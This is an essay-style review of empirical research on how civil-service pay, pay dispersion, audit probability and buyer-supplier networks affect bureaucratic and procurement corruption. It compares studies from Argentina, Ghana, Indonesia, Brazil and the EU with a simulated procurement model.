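Where officials are almost never caught, no affordable salary would be enough to prevent corruption, which may be why early comparisons between countries produced such discouraging figures. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) found in *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation* that low-income countries that paid civil servants better relative to other workers had less corruption, but they estimated that ending it through pay alone would take a very large rise. Their 2002 version put the necessary pay at three to seven times the manufacturing wage. The estimate came from country averages and a corruption index,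 and the causation may run the other way, since a government that loses money to corruption has less left for salaries.

Comparisons between countries can even show the opposite relationship. In *Does the Wage Gap between Private and Public Sectors Encourage Political Corruption?*, Podobnik, Vukovic and Stanley (2015) found that among 28 EU countries, those with more perceived corruption paid public employees a larger premium over private ones. They suggest that a corrupt, well-connected minority protects its privileges, though they say the correlation is not evidence of cause.

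Buenos Aires offers a better test of how pay and auditing work together. The city's 33 public hospitals bought their supplies separately, and in 1996 the city began a crackdown on corruption. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, compared the prices the hospitals paid for basic, identical goods. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months and then rose again, but stayed 10 per cent below their original level. Higher wages made no difference to prices while auditing was most intense, but once auditing eased to an intermediate level, a 10 per cent higher wage was associated with prices at least 2 per cent lower.

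The procurement model gives the same pattern, in which a modest pay rise makes a difference only at intermediate control probabilities. Above 0.167, an official on the average salary is already honest, so a rise changes nothing. Near zero, it is too small to matter. The fit is encouraging, although lower prices may also mean that buyers under scrutiny shopped more carefully.

In 2010, Ghana doubled police salaries without increasing enforcement, while neighbouring countries left salaries unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015), in *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?*, compared bribes on more than 2,100 truck journeys through the region. According to the International Growth Centre's summary, *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, officers took bribes less often, but put 19 per cent more effort into collecting them and took 25 to 28 per cent more each time, and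 the total that drivers paid went up. One proposed explanation is that better-paid officers felt entitled to a higher income. A model with a fixed bribe cannot produce this result, so the model must let the official choose how much to demand.

The largest recent study suggests the opposite. In many European countries, the law raises a mayor's salary when the town's population passes a threshold. Towns just above and just below the threshold should be similar except for the mayor's pay, so a sudden difference in corruption between them is probably due to pay. Klasnja and colleagues used 97 such thresholds in 11 EU countries and more than 2.4 million contracts from 2006 to 2020. On average, a mayor's monthly pay rose by about 15 per cent at the threshold, from roughly €2,650 to €3,050, adjusted for local prices.

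| Thresholds included | Number | Fall in the risk index | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only politicians' pay changes | 25 | 0.078 | 67% |
| Up to two other policies change as well | 53 | 0.051 | about 20% |
| All | 97 | 0.02 | about 5% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, but it uses only 165 municipalities, about 1 per cent of the total. Its percentage is also uncertain, because it assumes an index of 0.12 just below the threshold. The plotted averages for these thresholds drop from about 0.30 to 0.18, a fall of 40 per cent. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. When Romania introduced six new thresholds in 2018, a new gap in the index appeared at them.

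For comparison, a 15 per cent rise in the average salary in the procurement game, at a control probability of 0.1, reduces the equilibrium share of corrupt contractors from 49 to 40 per cent. The share of corrupt officials stays at 5 per cent. The European effect seems to have a different cause, so the overall fall in the game may not confirm the model. Klasnja and colleagues compared mayors in Italy and Portugal who could stand again with those who could not, and the results suggest that better pay works mainly by attracting different people to the job. The procurement model has the same 500 officials throughout, so a pay rise can only change how they behave. To represent the European result, the model would need officials who leave and applicants who respond to the salary.

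An official who is dismissed loses future bribes as well as future salary, so the prospect of stealing more later can restrain theft today. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) call this the golden goose effect in *Corruption Dynamics*. They compared official records of an Indian employment scheme with household surveys before and after a rise in the legal wage, which also gave officials more to steal. They estimate that the effect cut the resulting increase in theft by about 64 per cent. A simple payoff table leaves this effect out if players compare only the current round's earnings.

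People who want favours may use means other than bribes. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, higher pay for local executives in Italy reduced malfeasance in procurement, but criminal groups attacked the executives more often. A model in which contractors can only offer money or refrain would leave out these attacks, so the higher pay would look like a complete success.

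### The dispersion of pay

Many studies have tested how the level of pay affects corruption, but hardly any have tested the effect of its dispersion. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, by Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin, comes closest. It follows several dozen countries over time and measures inequality as the pay of a public employee at the 90th percentile divided by that of one at the 10th. This ratio had no significant effect on corruption by itself, but higher public pay went with less corruption where the ratio was below about 5 and with more where it was above 6.

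This claim differs from the procurement model's, in which unequal salaries themselves increase corruption in small groups. The policy advice also differs, as the authors think that widening the pay scale might reduce corruption in countries such as Albania, where public pay is low, by helping to attract and keep capable senior officials.

The study also relies on perception indices, as the authors acknowledge. This matters because, as they suggest in one of their explanations, auditors may try harder to expose officials who earn far more than others. Unequal pay would then increase the corruption that people hear about without increasing the amount that occurs.

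The ratios are still useful for setting a realistic range. The procurement model's dispersions of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to 90/10 ratios of about 1.7, 3.4 and 8.4. Public-sector ratios in the study ran from 2.4 in Slovakia to 10.3 in Russia. The model's lowest dispersion is therefore below that of any public sector in the study, though it might suit officials in one grade of one department. Officials in the model all do the same job, so pay within a grade would be the better match, but the national ratios do not measure that. A direct test would need a reform that changed the spread of pay within a grade without changing the average.

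### The chance of detection

Olken's villages provide the best-known test of auditing. Before construction began, he randomly chose some villages to be told that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. In those villages, 19.2 per cent of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 27.7 per cent in the others. Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of about 5 to 9 percentage points, and Olken settles on about 8.

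Why did so much still disappear when an audit was certain? The control probability in a model is the product of several chances:

$$c = a \times d \times s,$$

where $a$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ the chance that it proves wrongdoing and $s$ the chance that a penalty follows. Olken raised $a$ from 0.04 to 1. If an audit leads to a penalty one time in ten, $c$ rises only from 0.004 to 0.1. The auditors did find something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly missing receipts and improper tendering, which seldom prove theft. The threat seems to have worked better where officials had more to lose. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of the money went missing.

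With audits, missing spending was lower across the whole range of villages, from those with the least theft to those with the most. This fits poorly with models that have two types of player. If audits had turned some thieves honest and left the rest unchanged, the worst villages should have looked much the same as before. Measurement error makes the pattern less clear, but many teams each stealing a little less would explain it better than fewer teams stealing. The villages also built the roads without contractors, so the closest design is the one in which a manager chooses what share of the pool to keep, on a continuous scale.

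Officials appear to have found other ways to benefit. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than elsewhere, a large difference when only 30 per cent of households had such work. The officials may have wanted reliable workers or replaced theft with favours that auditors did not check. A switch from theft to favours would count as honesty in a model with only one kind of misconduct.

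In a separate part of the experiment, Olken tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no significant effect on missing funds overall. Olken suggests that villagers had a strong personal reason to check wages, while checking the gravel would have helped everybody and was easier to leave to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem outside the laboratory, and it is a reason to give each citizen a separate incentive to monitor each kind of theft.

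The same audit risk can have different effects within one government, as an experiment in Brazil found. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes work with the federal audit agency, which randomly selected 120 municipalities and told them that 30 of them would be audited a year later. This raised their audit risk from about 5 to 25 per cent. The share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. Health services did not improve, and compliance with the rules for cash transfers did not change.

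Litschig and Zamboni attribute the contrast to the other two factors in the product. A procurement officer leaves a paper trail and risks prison, whereas patients' complaints about a closed clinic are hard to prove and at worst get staff dismissed. The cash transfers were already mostly in order, perhaps because neighbours can see how many children a family has. A modeller should therefore set the control probability separately for each activity, even when one agency audits them all.

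An effect size from one country also can't easily be applied to another, because studies can measure corruption differently. The Brazilian figure counts money in purchases that auditors judged corrupt, while the Indonesian one counts only the money that disappeared. On these different measures, the Brazilian fall in procurement corruption looks six times as large as the Indonesian fall in missing funds per percentage point of extra audit risk.

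Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8 per cent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent. They attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of penalties other than losing an election. Most of the models here treat the chance of punishment as fixed and known to the players, but these results suggest that officials revise their estimate of it after an audit.

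Tender data can be misleading when used to test the effects of auditing. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits in Chile led public bodies to use fewer auctions and reduced competition among suppliers. Auctions involve more rules, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on them as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. This gave officials who wanted to avoid trouble a reason to avoid auctions. Closed procedures and single bidders are two of the six warning signs in the European index, so a similar audit programme in Europe could make procurement look more corrupt even if bribery had not increased.

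### Who deals with whom

The procurement model matches players at random, so a given official and contractor can expect to meet once in 500 rounds. Real officials and firms meet far more often, and tender records show which firms bid against each other.

Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, linked firms that bid for the same contracts and looked for groups among them. They measured each group's cohesion, which is high when all its members often bid alongside one another, and its exclusivity, which is high when they rarely bid alongside outsiders. A known cartel in the market for school milk scored high on both. In data on nearly 150,000 public contracts from the country of Georgia, groups that scored high on both were more likely to show the usual signs of a cartel. Wachs and Kertész also used a simulation to reproduce the link between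 a group's structure and its ability to cooperate.

A ring's cohesion depends on how often its members meet as well as on its size. Five firms that meet every month can punish a member who undercuts them, which they could not do if they met once a decade. However, a cohesive group may be made up of honest specialists who are the only local firms able to do the work, so the method identifies groups to investigate rather than proven cartels.

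Later work applies the idea to officials as well as firms. In *Corruption risk in contracting markets* (2021), Wachs, Fazekas and Kertész mapped the links between public buyers and suppliers in more than 4 million EU contracts. Risky contracts clustered in every country, among the central buyers and suppliers in some and at the edges of the market in others. More centralised markets tended to be riskier. A simulation in which anyone can deal with anyone cannot produce such clusters, even if it matches a country's average risk.

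In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen (2025) studied another kind of tie, in auctions where officials manipulate the rules for scoring bids. The winners in corrupt auctions tended to be local, state-owned and less productive firms. Chen estimates that anonymous evaluation of the calls for tender would raise social welfare by 10 per cent, by removing suspicious rules and bringing in more bidders. In a model, this reform would mean hiding the contractor's identity from the official, which has an effect only if the official would otherwise treat some contractors differently.

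None of these studies tests the claim that officials with more colleagues to copy are less corrupt. Tender data record deals but don't show whose earnings an official knows about. Staff records that show who shares an office or has transferred from another department would be a better starting point.

### Whether laboratory bribery predicts conduct outside

Field data are scarce for most of the factors these models vary, so modellers will often have to rely on experiments. Armantier and Boly (2013) tested whether that is reasonable by running closely related bribery experiments in a laboratory in Canada and in the field in Burkina Faso. In both, an exam candidate offered the grader money for a better mark. Most changes to the conditions had similar effects in the two settings, and paying graders more made them less willing to take the bribe in each. These results support using experiments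 to predict how people respond to a change in conditions, but they do not show that real officials take bribes as often as participants in a laboratory.

Armand and colleagues (2023) had local leaders and citizens in Mozambique play a corruption game, and separately observed whether the same leaders misappropriated community money. Citizens tended to send bribes to the leaders who misappropriated it. Bribes in the game were therefore informative about real corruption, though this may be partly because citizens already knew about their leaders. Anonymous students in a laboratory have no such knowledge, so their choices could be less informative.

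Trials in real administrations remain rare. In *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues (2021) searched for randomised studies of measures against administrative corruption up to 2018 and found 25 in laboratories and only four in the field. Overall, the measures reduced corruption. Monitoring and penalties worked better than organisational or cultural reforms, and the measures reduced embezzlement more than bribery.

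The authors warn that monitoring and penalties may have an advantage only because of the laboratory setting, where participants react within minutes. A change in an office's culture may take years, and a one-hour session would miss it. Combined measures worked better than single ones. A high chance of detection had no effect when fines were low, so researchers who vary only the number of audits in an experiment or model may conclude that auditing is useless when the real problem is that fines are too low.
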